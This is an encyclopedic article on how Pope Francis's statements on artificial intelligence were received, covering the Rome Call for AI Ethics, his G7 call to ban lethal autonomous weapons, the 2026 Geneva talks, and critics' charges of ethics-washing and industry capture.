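# How Pope Francis's statements on artificial intelligence were received and criticised

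## What Francis said about AI

Pope Francis led the Catholic Church from March 2013 until his death in April 2025. In his last five years he spoke often about artificial intelligence (AI), to technology executives and heads of government as well as to believers. Most of the public argument about his views stems from five texts dating from February 2020 to January 2025. Commentators have disagreed about whether his call for a ban on autonomous weapons was right and useful, whether the ethics pledge he backed was vague and too close to industry, and whether he understood AI and its gravest risks.

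Three of the five texts are Francis's own: a message for the World Day of Peace, a speech to the G7 and a short message to religious leaders in Hiroshima. The Rome Call for AI Ethics came from a Vatican academy and *Antiqua et nova* came from two Vatican departments, but critics often treat both as his own words.

### The Rome Call, February 2020

The Pontifical Academy for Life's *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, dated 28 February 2020, is a voluntary pledge to develop AI for the good of people and the environment. The Academy is the Vatican's bioethics body and had earlier helped shape the church's positions on stem cell research, gene editing and cloning.

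The Rome Call's *The Call for AI Ethics was signed in Rome* (2022), a press release first issued on the day of the signing, lists five initial signatories: Archbishop Vincenzo Paglia, the Academy's president; Brad Smith, president of Microsoft; John Kelly III, executive vice president of IBM; Qu Dongyu, head of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO); and Paola Pisano for the Italian government. *In A.I., what would Jesus do?* (Kahn, 2020), a report for Fortune magazine, also counts David Sassoli, then president of the European Parliament, but the organisers say only that he took part in the ceremony. The University of Notre Dame's *Looking Back at the Rome Call for AI Ethics* lists the same five signatory bodies as the press release, with Italy's innovation ministry as the Italian signatory, so Sassoli probably attended without signing.

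The pledge has sections on ethics, education and rights, and ends with six principles:

1. Transparency: AI systems must, in principle, be explainable.
2. Inclusion: AI should take account of everyone's needs, so that all can benefit and develop.
3. Responsibility: the people who design and deploy AI must act responsibly and openly.
4. Impartiality: they must not create bias or act on it.
5. Reliability: AI systems must work reliably.
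6. Security and privacy: AI systems must work securely and respect their users' privacy.

The sponsors called this approach "algor-ethics", a word Francis had used in a November 2019 speech for the ethical development of algorithms. They also favoured new regulation, especially for riskier technologies such as facial recognition.

The Rome Call campaign's website now words some of the principles more strictly than the 2020 text did. "Responsibility" has become "accountability", meaning that someone must always answer for what a machine does. AI systems must now be "understandable to all", whereas the 2020 text said they must be explainable "in principle". Signatories now "commit to follow and comply with" the principles, a firmer promise than in 2020, when the sponsors expressed "their desire to work together" on them.

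Because companies signed a text that is not legally binding, two terms recur in arguments about it. Ethics-washing means using statements of principle to look responsible and ward off binding rules. Regulatory capture means that companies shape the rules that should restrain them.

Francis supported the Call from the first day, though he did not sign it and it is not a papal text. In an address that Paglia read out for him, *Meeting with the Participants in the Plenary Assembly* (2020), Francis called the pledge "an important step" and wrote that it was "not enough simply to trust in the moral sense of researchers and developers". He also asked for new social bodies that could speak for users and educators. He later set up the RenAIssance Foundation to spread the Call, as the Rome Call campaign records.

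Jewish and Muslim delegations joined the Rome Call in January 2023, at a meeting in the Vatican with Rabbi Eliezer Simha Weisz and Sheikh Abdallah bin Bayyah. In his *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Rome Call" Meeting* (2023), Francis said the pledge could be a "useful tool for a common dialogue". He also said that nobody should leave a decision about an asylum seeker's life and future to an algorithm. Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury and the senior bishop of the Anglican Communion, endorsed the Call in spring 2024 (Vatican News, 2024). The network equipment maker Cisco signed in April 2024. After Francis's death, the chip designer Qualcomm signed in June 2025 and the software company Salesforce in October 2025.

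### The Peace message, December 2023

Every year the pope publishes a message for the World Day of Peace, which the Catholic Church observes on 1 January. He addresses it to governments and people of other faiths as well as to Catholics. The 2024 message was about AI. Francis dated it 8 December 2023, and the Vatican released it on 14 December, according to *World Day of Peace 2024* by the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, a Vatican department. Francis alone signed the message, which is papal teaching in his own name but places no legal duty on any state.

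Francis (2023) made his main demand in the last of the eight sections of *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, where he urged nations to "adopt a binding international treaty that regulates the development and use of artificial intelligence". He argued that states should regulate AI at home, but that because the technology crosses borders, international organisations would have to help states reach agreements and coordinate their enforcement. He wanted the rules to encourage good practice as well as prevent harm, and the poor and the powerless to have a voice in the debate. He did not list the uses that a treaty should forbid.

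In earlier sections, he explained why he thought voluntary good conduct would not be enough. He wrote that nobody should simply presume that the designers of algorithms will act ethically, and he asked for bodies to examine ethical problems and protect the people affected. Most of the harms he had in mind were near-term, such as text generators that produce plausible falsehoods, and automated judgments about mortgages, jobs, asylum or the chance that a convict will reoffend. He also worried about systems that rank citizens, and about job losses that benefit a few.

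Part of the sixth section is about lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Francis wrote that remote control had already made military operations feel more distant, weakening people's sense of the devastation and of their own responsibility for it. He argued that a machine can never be morally responsible, because moral judgment is more than a collection of algorithms. He therefore demanded "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight of weapon systems", but did not ask for a ban in this text.

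### The G7 address, June 2024

Francis asked for one six months later, on 14 June 2024, when he spoke in Puglia, southern Italy, to the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large economies. He was the first pope to address a G7 summit, as White (2024) reported in the National Catholic Reporter.

Francis told the leaders that AI is an unusual tool because it can make its own choices in pursuing a goal that people have set. He distinguished these choices, which a machine makes by fixed criteria or statistical inference, from decisions. People can both choose and decide, and in his account a decision requires practical wisdom about what is at stake. He argued that people who handed decisions about their lives to machines would therefore lose something that belongs to human dignity.

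He applied this to war. In the English text, published in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), he called it urgent to "reconsider the development and use" of lethal autonomous weapons "and ultimately ban their use". He then said, "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being", the sentence that people have quoted most often since.

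Francis called for a ban on the use of such weapons, but asked only to "reconsider" their development. The first step, he said, was a commitment to greater human control over them. The official English text has "proper human control", but Francis spoke in Italian, and his phrase, *significativo controllo umano*, is closer to "meaningful human control", a standard expression in arms-control debates.

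The rest of the address concerns ethics and politics. Francis welcomed the Rome Call as a set of principles that different cultures, religions and companies could share. He ended by saying that everyone should use AI well, but that governments are responsible for creating the conditions for that.

The Press Office's Italian bulletin, *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024), contains two versions of the speech, the long official text and a transcript of what Francis said. He told the leaders that he had a long version and a short one and would read only the short one. The spoken version keeps the passage on weapons almost word for word but leaves out the whole section on how AI works, including the remarks on generative AI (systems that produce text or images).

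### The Hiroshima message, July 2024

Less than a month later, religious leaders met to sign the Rome Call in Hiroshima, which the United States had destroyed with an atomic bomb in 1945. The Holy See Press Office's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024) reports that eleven world religions were represented at the meeting on 9 and 10 July, which had more than 150 participants and added sixteen signatories. Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís took part alongside Christians, Jews and Muslims. The organisers reasoned that the Call now represented most of the world's people, since 85 percent identify with a religion. That estimate is generous, because a leader's signature does not establish what the followers think.

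Francis did not attend, but he sent a signed message, which Paglia read aloud. It is a conference greeting, slighter than the Peace message, and much of it quotes the G7 address. He repeated his request for a ban on the use of lethal autonomous weapons and his sentence about machines and human life, and the city gave both added weight. Francis (2024), in *Safeguarding human dignity in this new era of machines*, also made a new request, asking his listeners to show the world that they stood together in seeking "a proactive commitment to protect human dignity". He told them that the cultural riches of peoples and religions had a part to play in regulating AI.

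Two more documents from Hiroshima came from people other than Francis. The organisers issued the Hiroshima Appeal, which called for an immediate end to all armed conflicts. The Catholic Review reported that Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan priest who teaches ethics at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, presented an addendum on generative AI to the Rome Call.

### *Antiqua et nova*, January 2025

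The longest of the five texts, *Antiqua et Nova* (Latin for "ancient and new"), is a note of 117 numbered paragraphs on artificial and human intelligence. The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith, which oversees Catholic doctrine, wrote it with the Dicastery for Culture and Education. The heads of the two Vatican departments, Cardinals Víctor Manuel Fernández and José Tolentino de Mendonça, signed it with two of their officials. Francis approved the note on 14 January 2025 and ordered its publication. It appeared on 28 January, about three months before he died.

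His approval gives the note more weight than an ordinary departmental paper, but does not make him its author. A later note from the doctrinal department, on the Virgin Mary, helps to show how much weight. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, approved it, and Fernández presented it in November 2025. According to *Mary, mother of Jesus and all believers, is not co-redeemer, Vatican says* (2025), a report carried by the United States bishops' conference (USCCB), Fernández said that the note's teaching became part of the church's "ordinary magisterium", or regular teaching, and that Catholics must consider it authoritative. He was speaking only about the note on Mary, but Francis had approved *Antiqua et nova* in the same way, so its standing is probably similar.

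The two departments wrote mainly for the parents, teachers, pastors and bishops who pass on the faith. Above all, they demanded that AI complement human intelligence and never replace it, and that people keep the final responsibility for any decision they make with its help. They also called for regulation that holds companies and other legal bodies to account for the AI they use. They said that nobody should pass off an AI system as a person, and that doing so to defraud people is a grave wrong. They also objected to the concentration of power over AI in a few companies.

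On weapons, the departments repeated Francis's request for a ban and quoted the sentence from his G7 speech. The note quotes him throughout, which may be one reason readers credit him with all of it. The departments wrote the passages around the quotations themselves, including the warning that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage and so weaken the principle that war must be a last resort.

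The note also covers the nature of intelligence, artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all intellectual tasks) and "existential risk". AI researchers discuss existential risk as catastrophic risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Alignment is their term for the related technical problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend.

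### Why a pope's words might count

A pope can make law only for the church and for Vatican City, a state of less than half a square kilometre, so he cannot regulate an AI company or disarm an army. But he can address more than a billion Catholics, and many other people hear him through the news.

Francis also had diplomats at the United Nations, where the Holy See, the church's central government, keeps a mission and takes part in debates. States discuss autonomous weapons there under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a result. Francis could reach leaders directly as well. On the day of his G7 address, he met the presidents of the United States and Brazil and the prime minister of India.

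Francis had unusual access to executives for a religious leader. Church officials had been talking to people from companies such as Google and LinkedIn for years, in meetings known as the Minerva Dialogues. Chuck Robbins, the chief executive of Cisco, met Francis privately before signing the Rome Call, according to the Catholic News Agency's *Cisco CEO meets Pope Francis, signs AI ethics pledge at Vatican* (2024). These contacts have continued under Leo XIV. When Leo published *Magnifica humanitas*, his encyclical on AI, on 25 May 2026, Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, spoke at the presentation, according to the USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026). An encyclical is a formal letter and one of the weightiest kinds of papal teaching. Francis never devoted one to AI, so praise or criticism of *Magnifica humanitas* applies to Leo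 rather than to him.

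## Support for his moral case and the dispute over banning autonomous weapons

A ban on lethal autonomous weapons was Francis's most specific request to governments, and people well outside the church supported it. They valued him above all for asking who may decide to kill, while diplomats were mostly discussing law and technical safeguards.

Governments have discussed these weapons under the CCW since 2014, and since 2017 mainly in a group of government experts in Geneva. In *The road less travelled*, Blanchard (2024), a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, argued that legal arguments dominated those talks and that the moral ones remained underdeveloped. He noted that the group's mandate is to draw on legal, military and technological expertise, but not on ethics. Delegates with moral worries had therefore raised them under the heading of "meaningful human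 control", a phrase that lawyers could also use. By 2024 the phrase had lost much of its appeal, and the experts had moved on to safeguards and ways of reducing risk. Blanchard argued that people who set out to manage a weapon's risks have already accepted its use. Francis did not accept the use of these weapons, and seven weeks after Blanchard's essay he used the Italian equivalent of "meaningful human control" when he addressed the G7 leaders.

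Francis was not the first to ask the question, though his supporters can credit him with giving it a far larger audience. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, wrote in 2013 that machines should not have the power to decide who lives and who dies, even if they could meet every legal requirement. The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales recalls in *The Church's call to put emerging technology at the service of humanity* that Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, made a similar point that November.

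### The people who backed him

In *Future of Life Institute Statement on the Pope's G7 AI Speech*, released four days after the G7 address, Tegmark (2024) backed Francis's call for urgent political action. He took the call to include both a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and "ensuring that future AI systems stay under human control". Max Tegmark, a physicist who works on AI, is president of the institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology.

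The second half of that reading goes somewhat beyond the G7 address. Francis asked for human control over the choices that AI programs make, but his examples included judges who use software to help set prison sentences. The address is mainly about the danger of people giving decisions away. Tegmark's institute also worries about systems so capable that nobody could take the decisions back, which is a separate but compatible concern.

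Catholic peace campaigners had praised the Vatican's position three years earlier, on the basis of Francis's previous warnings and his diplomats' work. In September 2020 he had told the UN General Assembly that autonomous weapons could "irreversibly alter the nature of warfare" by detaching it further from human agency. Sadowski (2021), in *Push to ban 'killer robots' gets a boost from the Vatican*, interviewed Jonathan Frerichs, who represented the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International at UN disarmament talks. Frerichs said many organisations and governments agreed that nobody should hand life-and-death decisions to a machine, and that "the Holy See has said it as well as anybody". He was praising an ally, since Pax Christi belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, then a coalition of 180 non-governmental organisations.

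Maryann Cusimano Love, who teaches international politics at the Catholic University of America, had a more practical reason for welcoming the church's involvement. She told Sadowski that the makers of arms and AI want to sell their products, so people tend to consider ethics late, although they should do so while engineers are still developing a weapon. By her standard the G7 address was a little weak, since the ban Francis requested did not cover development. His diplomats had gone further in a December 2021 position paper, asking for a moratorium on both development and use until states agreed on a treaty, as the Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales records.

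Human Rights Watch, which co-founded the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2013, returned to Francis's speech in *Vatican Urges Strict Regulation of Artificial Intelligence in War* (2026), which welcomed the encyclical of his successor, Leo XIV. It presented the speech as one of a series of Vatican appeals that Leo has continued. Both popes, it wrote, had argued that surrendering lethal decisions to algorithms degrades human dignity and stops politicians and commanders from feeling the moral weight of their actions. Its own phrase for what Francis had addressed was "existential threat". Human Rights Watch also wanted undecided governments to take the Vatican's view into account before talks in November.

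Fox News reported that Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's permanent observer in Geneva, drew heavily on Francis's speeches and writings in a statement at the expert talks on autonomous weapons in August 2024. Balestrero quoted Francis's remarks on human control from his G7 address and asked delegates to keep human dignity and ethics at the centre of their work. According to Word on Fire's *No Machine Should Choose* (2024), he also used Francis's distinction between choices and decisions.

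### Tributes after his death

When Francis died in April 2025, several people said AI was one of the subjects on which he had led. The Jesuit magazine America credited the Vatican under Francis with drawing attention to autonomous weapons, previously an arcane issue. Coda Story, a news outlet that had spent a year investigating the beliefs of Silicon Valley's AI pioneers, said the church's approach to technology was in many ways ahead of governments'. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, told its reporter that "Francis understood the impact of lies". She had warned him about social media algorithms that reward falsehood.

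In The Valley Catholic's *Pope Francis and the Ethics of AI*, Father Brendan McGuire, a parish priest in Silicon Valley, called the pope's work on AI ethics one of his most forward-looking contributions. McGuire was not a neutral judge, since he had co-founded an institute with one of the Vatican departments that wrote *Antiqua et nova*.

Molly Kinder, who studies AI and work at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, had spoken at a Vatican workshop on AI. In *The unexpected visionary*, she presented Francis as an unlikely visionary who judged progress by how well technology serves people. After his death, she argued in Brookings' *The moral dimension of AI for work and workers* that Silicon Valley should not decide the future alone and that society needs moral voices, whether from the Catholic Church or elsewhere.

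People rarely criticise the dead in tributes, and most of these tributes to Francis were about work, truth and dignity rather than weapons. Disarmament specialists also had his work on nuclear weapons to remember. Pugwash (2025), an organisation of scientists opposed to such weapons, mourned him as a champion of nuclear disarmament.

### Whether a ban could work

Robert Latiff shared the moral concern but thought a treaty was the wrong remedy. He was a retired US Air Force major general and a Catholic who taught the ethics of emerging technologies at the University of Notre Dame. He spoke to Sadowski in 2021, before the G7 address, in response to the treaty campaign that the Vatican had joined, but his reasons apply equally to what Francis asked for in 2024.

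Latiff's main reason was that a treaty is only useful if states can verify it, and verifying one on AI in weapons would be almost impossible. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a human order may look exactly like one that does not, because the difference can lie entirely in the software. None of the campaigners in Sadowski's report answered this point. States have banned weapons without an inspection system before, in the Biological Weapons Convention, but the Soviet Union then ran a large secret programme in breach of it, so that precedent supports Latiff at least as much as his opponents.

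He also thought that existing law was sufficient. He cited Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which a state that develops a new weapon must review whether international law would prohibit it. The United States has never ratified the protocol, although its military reviews new weapons under its own rules. Each government conducts its own review, so the process depends heavily on its good faith. A legal review also cannot settle Heyns and Francis's objection that a machine should not choose to kill someone even where the killing would be lawful.

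Latiff also doubted that a ban was realistic. "You're not going to ban warfare," he said, and he expected countries to go on developing these weapons whatever campaigners wanted. He hoped instead that the leading powers would agree not to spread them and would use them only on well-defined battlefields. In the Word on Fire essay, a Catholic writer who shares the Vatican's moral aim similarly thought rival national interests would make a universal ban hard to reach, and proposed strict regulation and meaningful human control as an interim measure. Francis, too, wanted greater human control as a first step.

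The Catholic Bishops' Conference of England and Wales concedes that there is a humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, which may be more precise, kill fewer civilians and leave less room for fear or vengeance. The bishops answer, quoting the Holy See, that decisions over life and death call for compassion and insight, which nobody can program. This will convince people who already believe that a human being must make the decision, but not those who care most about the number of dead, because the bishops would insist on human supervision even if machines killed fewer civilians.

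The Holy See has a more practical answer to governments that say somebody else will build the weapons if they do not. In 2014 its diplomats argued that smaller states and armed groups probably could not develop complex autonomous weapons, but could copy them once larger states had built them. Drones have spread in roughly this way. Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has worked in humanitarian aid in Nigeria, writes that fewer than ten countries had armed drones in 2010 and that more than forty have them now. The risk of copying gives the leading powers a selfish reason for restraint, and it supports Latiff's idea of a non-proliferation agreement as well as a ban.

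Frerichs answered those who thought a ban unrealistic by pointing to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which came into force in January 2021 without any of the nuclear powers. He admitted that "the big powers are not joining it" but thought it worth having anyway. Francis had some part in that treaty. Alicia Sanders-Zakre, of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, told America magazine that his rejection of nuclear deterrence was "really fundamental and pivotal" to the campaign. The Holy See was among the first to sign and ratify the treaty, in September 2017. But his Hiroshima speech condemning the mere possession of nuclear weapons came two years later, so any help he gave in creating the treaty must have come through earlier statements and his diplomats.

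About half the world's countries support the nuclear treaty, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it. If a ban on autonomous weapons followed the same course, campaigners might well get their treaty, but it would not bind the countries most able to build the weapons.

### The Geneva conference of November 2026

By May 2026, 130 states had expressed support for a binding instrument to prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons, by Human Rights Watch's count. The UN General Assembly had also passed resolutions on the subject in three consecutive years. Owuamanam reports votes of 166 to 3 in December 2024 and 164 to 6 a year later. These resolutions do not oblige states to give up any weapon, and a government can vote for a resolution without wanting a treaty.

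The parties to the CCW met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to open negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traced how the wording changed. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. Russia and the United States gradually weakened the text, and by the early hours of Saturday, 21 November, the majority had dropped the word "protocol" and would accept "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

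The 128 parties will therefore try to draft, by consensus, an instrument that may or may not be binding. A group of experts will report back in 2028. *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) shows that Russia was not the only obstacle. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines, and two EU diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Tegmark called the outcome an "empty agreement" and blamed the consensus principle. Nicole van Rooijen, executive director of Stop Killer Robots, said the delay put civilians at risk.

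Latiff has so far been right that a ban was not coming. But the conference also made his alternative look unlikely, because it depended on the leading powers agreeing to limits. Russia would not accept even the word "restrictions", and the United States wanted non-binding guidelines. His argument about verification remains untested, because governments were still arguing about whether to negotiate.

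Under a consensus rule, one government can block a ban even if a moral appeal has persuaded more than a hundred others. The governments most likely to do so are those building the weapons. Bans are still possible under this rule. As Owuamanam points out, states used the CCW in 1995 to prohibit blinding laser weapons before their use had spread. But no government chose to block that ban. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now negotiate elsewhere, as Løvold thinks they must. States negotiated the nuclear ban at the UN by majority vote, and in a similar process each government that a pope or a campaigner persuaded would add a vote.

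The failure in Geneva is poor evidence about Francis's influence, because he had been dead for nineteen months and Leo was by then the pope pressing for binding rules. The growth in support is not much better. Campaigners counted at least 30 countries in favour of a ban in 2021, but the 130 of 2026 include governments that want only regulation. Between those dates, the UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross jointly appealed for a treaty, as did Caribbean, Latin American and West African governments. Campaigners also say that armies tested or used such weapons in Ukraine and Gaza.

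The Holy See's campaign began before the G7 address and continued after Francis's death, so the effect of that one speech cannot be separated from the effect of the campaign. In *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*, Zengarini (2021) reported the Holy See's disappointment at how little the experts had done to start negotiations. The Holy See was still asking for a moratorium in February 2026, according to Crux's *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (2026).

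The governments that Francis addressed in Puglia did not do what he asked. The National Catholic Reporter noted in June 2024 that no American law prohibited the development or use of autonomous weapons, and in October 2026 the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to the diplomats, three of the G7 countries resisted binding rules in Geneva. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol. But the American, British and Japanese leaders who had listened to Francis were all out of office by then, so their successors' positions do not show whether he had persuaded them.

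## The Rome Call and the charge of serving industry

While governments were resisting binding rules on weapons, several large technology companies signed the Rome Call. Critics suspected that the companies signed because it required so little of them, and accused the Vatican of lending its reputation to Microsoft and IBM. The AI treaty that Francis later requested is open to the related complaint that he never explained what it should contain.

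### The case for working with companies

Microsoft did as much as the church to bring about the partnership. In 2018 Paolo Benanti, a Vatican consultant whom the press often called the pope's AI adviser, gave a speech on AI ethics. According to The Washington Post (2024), a senior Microsoft representative in Italy was in the audience, and the two men began to meet regularly. They brought in Archbishop Paglia, who wanted the Pontifical Academy for Life to look beyond subjects such as stem cell research. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, met Francis in February 2019. The Academy and Microsoft also agreed to sponsor a prize for a doctoral dissertation on AI in the service of human life, as Dobush (2019) reported in *That Time Microsoft President Brad Smith Met the Pope*.

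Paglia gave his reasons at the signing a year later. In *2020 General Assembly of The Pontifical Academy for Life* (Paglia, 2020), he argued that appeals to principle are almost useless once a product is "built and in the box". He wanted ethics considered at every stage, starting with the choice of projects to fund. Only the companies can let outsiders into those early stages, so his argument depends on their taking part. He added that no part of society could do the work alone, and called the pledge a first step.

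Bishop Paul Tighe, then secretary of the Vatican's culture council, told Green (2022) in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence* that AI was happening "much more in the commercial arena than in national governments and universities". Tighe was worried about who would set the rules, but his observation also gives another reason why the church went to the companies.

The executives saw a role for people outside the industry in guiding AI. Smith told GeekWire in January 2023 that responsible AI would take both self-regulation and law, and that progress by responsible companies would make legislation easier. USCCB's *North Star* quotes him at the Vatican that month calling AI "too important to be left to the technologists alone". John Kelly of IBM thought religious leaders could guide the human choices behind AI. In RAND's *Catholic Church and Tech Companies Join to Call for Transparency in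 AI* (2020), he recalled that Francis's main worry was whether AI would be available to everyone or would widen the gap between rich and poor.

Benanti made a more modest case for the Rome Call to Heuer (2025), in *The Pope's AI guru on the human impact of tech*. He described it as a setting in which companies, faiths, governments and universities can agree on ethics and then adjust what they do. A company might, for instance, require its engineers to take ethics classes. He said the Call "isn't a normative framework" and insisted that the organisers were not giving anyone "a stamp of approval".

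Paglia's staff had feared that Microsoft wanted that. "Maybe it's about sales," they warned him before he met Smith, according to Fox Business' *Pope Leo*, a Wall Street Journal report from June 2025. Paglia went ahead, and remembered the meeting as "almost love at first sight". The staff's concern was reasonable, because Microsoft needed the public to think well of AI and, as The Washington Post noted, had built one of the most sophisticated lobbying operations in the world. This commercial motive is a good reason to check whether the company keeps its promise, though it does not make the promise worthless.

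### Ethics-washing

The charge of ethics-washing came three days after the signing. *Vatican's AI ethics plan lacks the legal restrictions it needs* (2020), published by the technology news site The Next Web, objected that the six principles were already common in corporate ethics programmes, including Microsoft's. It found no specific mechanism for regulation in the pledge, and called for independent oversight and openness about how companies make their decisions.

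Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, wanted technology companies to have binding, detailed policies that would hold them accountable. "Specificity is critical," she said in *Catholic leaders call for ethical guidelines around AI*, Axios' report on the Rome Call. Her institute also wanted companies to open their technology to outside researchers and protect whistleblowers. Whittaker was talking about the companies, and Axios quoted no opinion from her on Francis or the Rome Call. But the pledge would not meet her standard, since it is not binding and includes neither of her institute's measures.

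A closer reading supports the complaint that the Rome Call lacks detail. In AI and Faith's *AI and Ethics*, the organisation's research director compared it with more than 30 other statements of AI principles and found it among the briefer and less explanatory. The principle of reliability, for example, requires only that AI systems work reliably. The research director also found no rule against harming people and no consequences for signatories that break their word. By contrast, a European Commission expert group had included passages on auditing and on redress for people whom AI has harmed. The Rome Call's sponsors could answer that they wanted a shared language rather than a manual, but without definitions it is hard to show that a company has broken a principle.

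Journalists gave different but accurate accounts of the pledge's position on facial recognition. The Next Web found no restriction on it, whereas Fox Business' *Vatican joins IBM, Microsoft to call for facial recognition regulation* presented the text as a demand for rules. In the official text from the Pontifical Academy for Life, the sponsors wrote that "new forms of regulation must be encouraged", especially for technologies with "a higher risk of impacting human rights, such as facial recognition". They did not say who should regulate these technologies or what the rules should forbid, so a company could sign the pledge and still sell facial recognition to a police force without breaking it.

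The sponsors were equally cautious about law in general, which they called indispensable only "in some cases". They also thought it essential to "consider" a duty to explain automated decisions, but did not accept one. Still, they asked for regulation, so a company would find little in the text to support an argument against it. The Next Web did not show that Microsoft or IBM had used the pledge in that way, and could hardly have done so only three days after the pledge.

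### Enforcement and effects

The organisers now ask new signatories for more than the pledge requires. According to the Rome Call's *Join Us* page, an organisation must make concrete commitments to apply the principles, report what it has done and promote the Call to others. It must not have acted against the principles in the past. In return, the organisers offer a place in their network and publicity on their website. But they name no auditor, set no deadline for the reports and give no procedure for expelling a signatory.

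The RenAIssance Foundation, which Francis set up to spread the Call, publishes reports on its own work. Its *Mission Report* (2024), which covers the year to October 2023, mostly records summits, signings and talks. It also lists three videos endorsing the Call, which Smith promoted on his personal social media accounts. The foundation also described research on the use of AI in managing migration, a subject that concerned Francis, but it did not assess whether any company had kept its promises.

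The organisers have been stricter about admission. Paglia told The Washington Post that the Chinese company Huawei had asked to join and that he had refused, "because we don't really know what the [people in charge there] think". This was a judgment about trust, not a finding that Huawei had broken a principle. Screening applicants also cannot catch a company that changes its conduct after signing.

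People affected by AI might have been good monitors of the signatories, but they were absent from the start. Marco Fioretti, an Italian technology writer who welcomed the church's interest in AI, asked in *Vatican calls for ethics* (Fioretti, 2020) why only large corporations and other big organisations had taken part. The pledge itself calls for everyone with a stake in AI to work together and for special protection of the weak. Universities and religious leaders have joined since, but the conditions for joining still give users, workers or migrants no role in checking the signatories. Francis had asked for something close to such a role on the day of the signing, when he called for social bodies that could speak for users.

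The best evidence that the pledge changed anything comes from Microsoft. Smith told The Washington Post that the company had developed a tool that could copy anyone's voice from a few seconds of sound, and "chose not to release that". The Post presented this as a business decision that the Vatican had influenced. Smith himself said only that the Rome principles had helped Microsoft to be "broad-minded" about AI in general. The obvious danger of fraud could have led Microsoft to the same decision.

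Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, described a more definite effect. She said the pledge's emphasis on inclusion had influenced the company's decision to start a fellowship for researchers and civil society leaders, largely from the Global South. The fellows have helped Microsoft test AI models in several languages. This benefit is believable, though small for a company of that size, and the only evidence is Microsoft's own account.

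Otherwise, the two companies mostly pointed to their own rules. When GeekWire asked Smith whether Microsoft's teams applied the Rome principles in their work, he said yes and cited the Responsible AI Standard the company had adopted the year before. On the pledge's first anniversary, FAO reported, Darío Gil of IBM listed the company's internal governance and risk checks. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a federal law governed its use. But both announcements came during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which explain the timing far better than the pledge the companies had signed in February.

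Saiman Pakpahan and Bambang Putra Ermansyah, two international relations scholars, doubted that such a pledge could work alone. In *The Rome Call and The Dynamics of Institutionalizing Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Pakpahan and Ermansyah, 2025), they used a model in which advocates introduce a norm, other organisations adopt and promote it, and it then becomes routine. They put the Rome Call at the second stage. They thought it "unrealistic" to expect companies to adopt it voluntarily without stringent regulation, because companies often place profit above ethics. They used only public documents and did not measure how the signatories behaved, but their conclusion fits the little that Microsoft and IBM have disclosed.

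### Regulatory capture and platitudes

In Mind Matters' *Why Does the Vatican Need Microsoft?*, Jay Richards worried that the pledge would lead to regulation that suited Microsoft and IBM. Richards is a Catholic and a senior fellow at the Discovery Institute, the conservative American think tank that runs the site. He argued that when large companies help governments write rules, they favour rules that hinder future competitors, and then defend those rules in the name of safety or the common good. He therefore distrusted a call for "new forms of regulation" that executives from IBM and Microsoft had signed, and thought the church should not have joined them.

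The Next Web similarly suspected that big technology companies had accepted new rules as inevitable and hoped to shape them. A company can certainly try to delay a law and, when that fails, try to write it. But the pledge is weak evidence of regulatory capture, because it contains no licence, technical standard or fee that would burden a small company more than a large one.

The G7's work on AI is slightly better evidence. The Washington Post reported that the Rome Call had informed the group's discussions of a code of conduct for AI. In June 2024, with the Vatican's support, G7 leaders announced a label for companies that follow voluntary guidelines on reporting and monitoring risks. According to the Wall Street Journal report, a number of companies prefer this kind of measure to binding law. The label is not capture in Richards's sense, however, because competitors can trade without it.

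When IBM signed the pledge, it also had a deal with the Vatican-owned Bambino Gesù Children's Hospital in Rome to develop technology for diagnosing brain tumours faster, Fox Business reported at the time. This deal and the dissertation prize gave church officials a reason to be lenient with IBM and Microsoft, which is one more argument for an outside auditor, though neither shows that a company dictated the text.

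Richards also complained that the pledge was full of things nobody would dispute, with a few theological truisms and no fresh Catholic view. AI and Faith's research director, who wrote from a Jewish perspective, found no mention of God or of any religion's teaching, and noted that the sponsors had drawn on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead. They may have left out Catholic doctrine on purpose so that companies, a UN agency and other religions could sign more easily, but as a result almost any organisation could have written the document.

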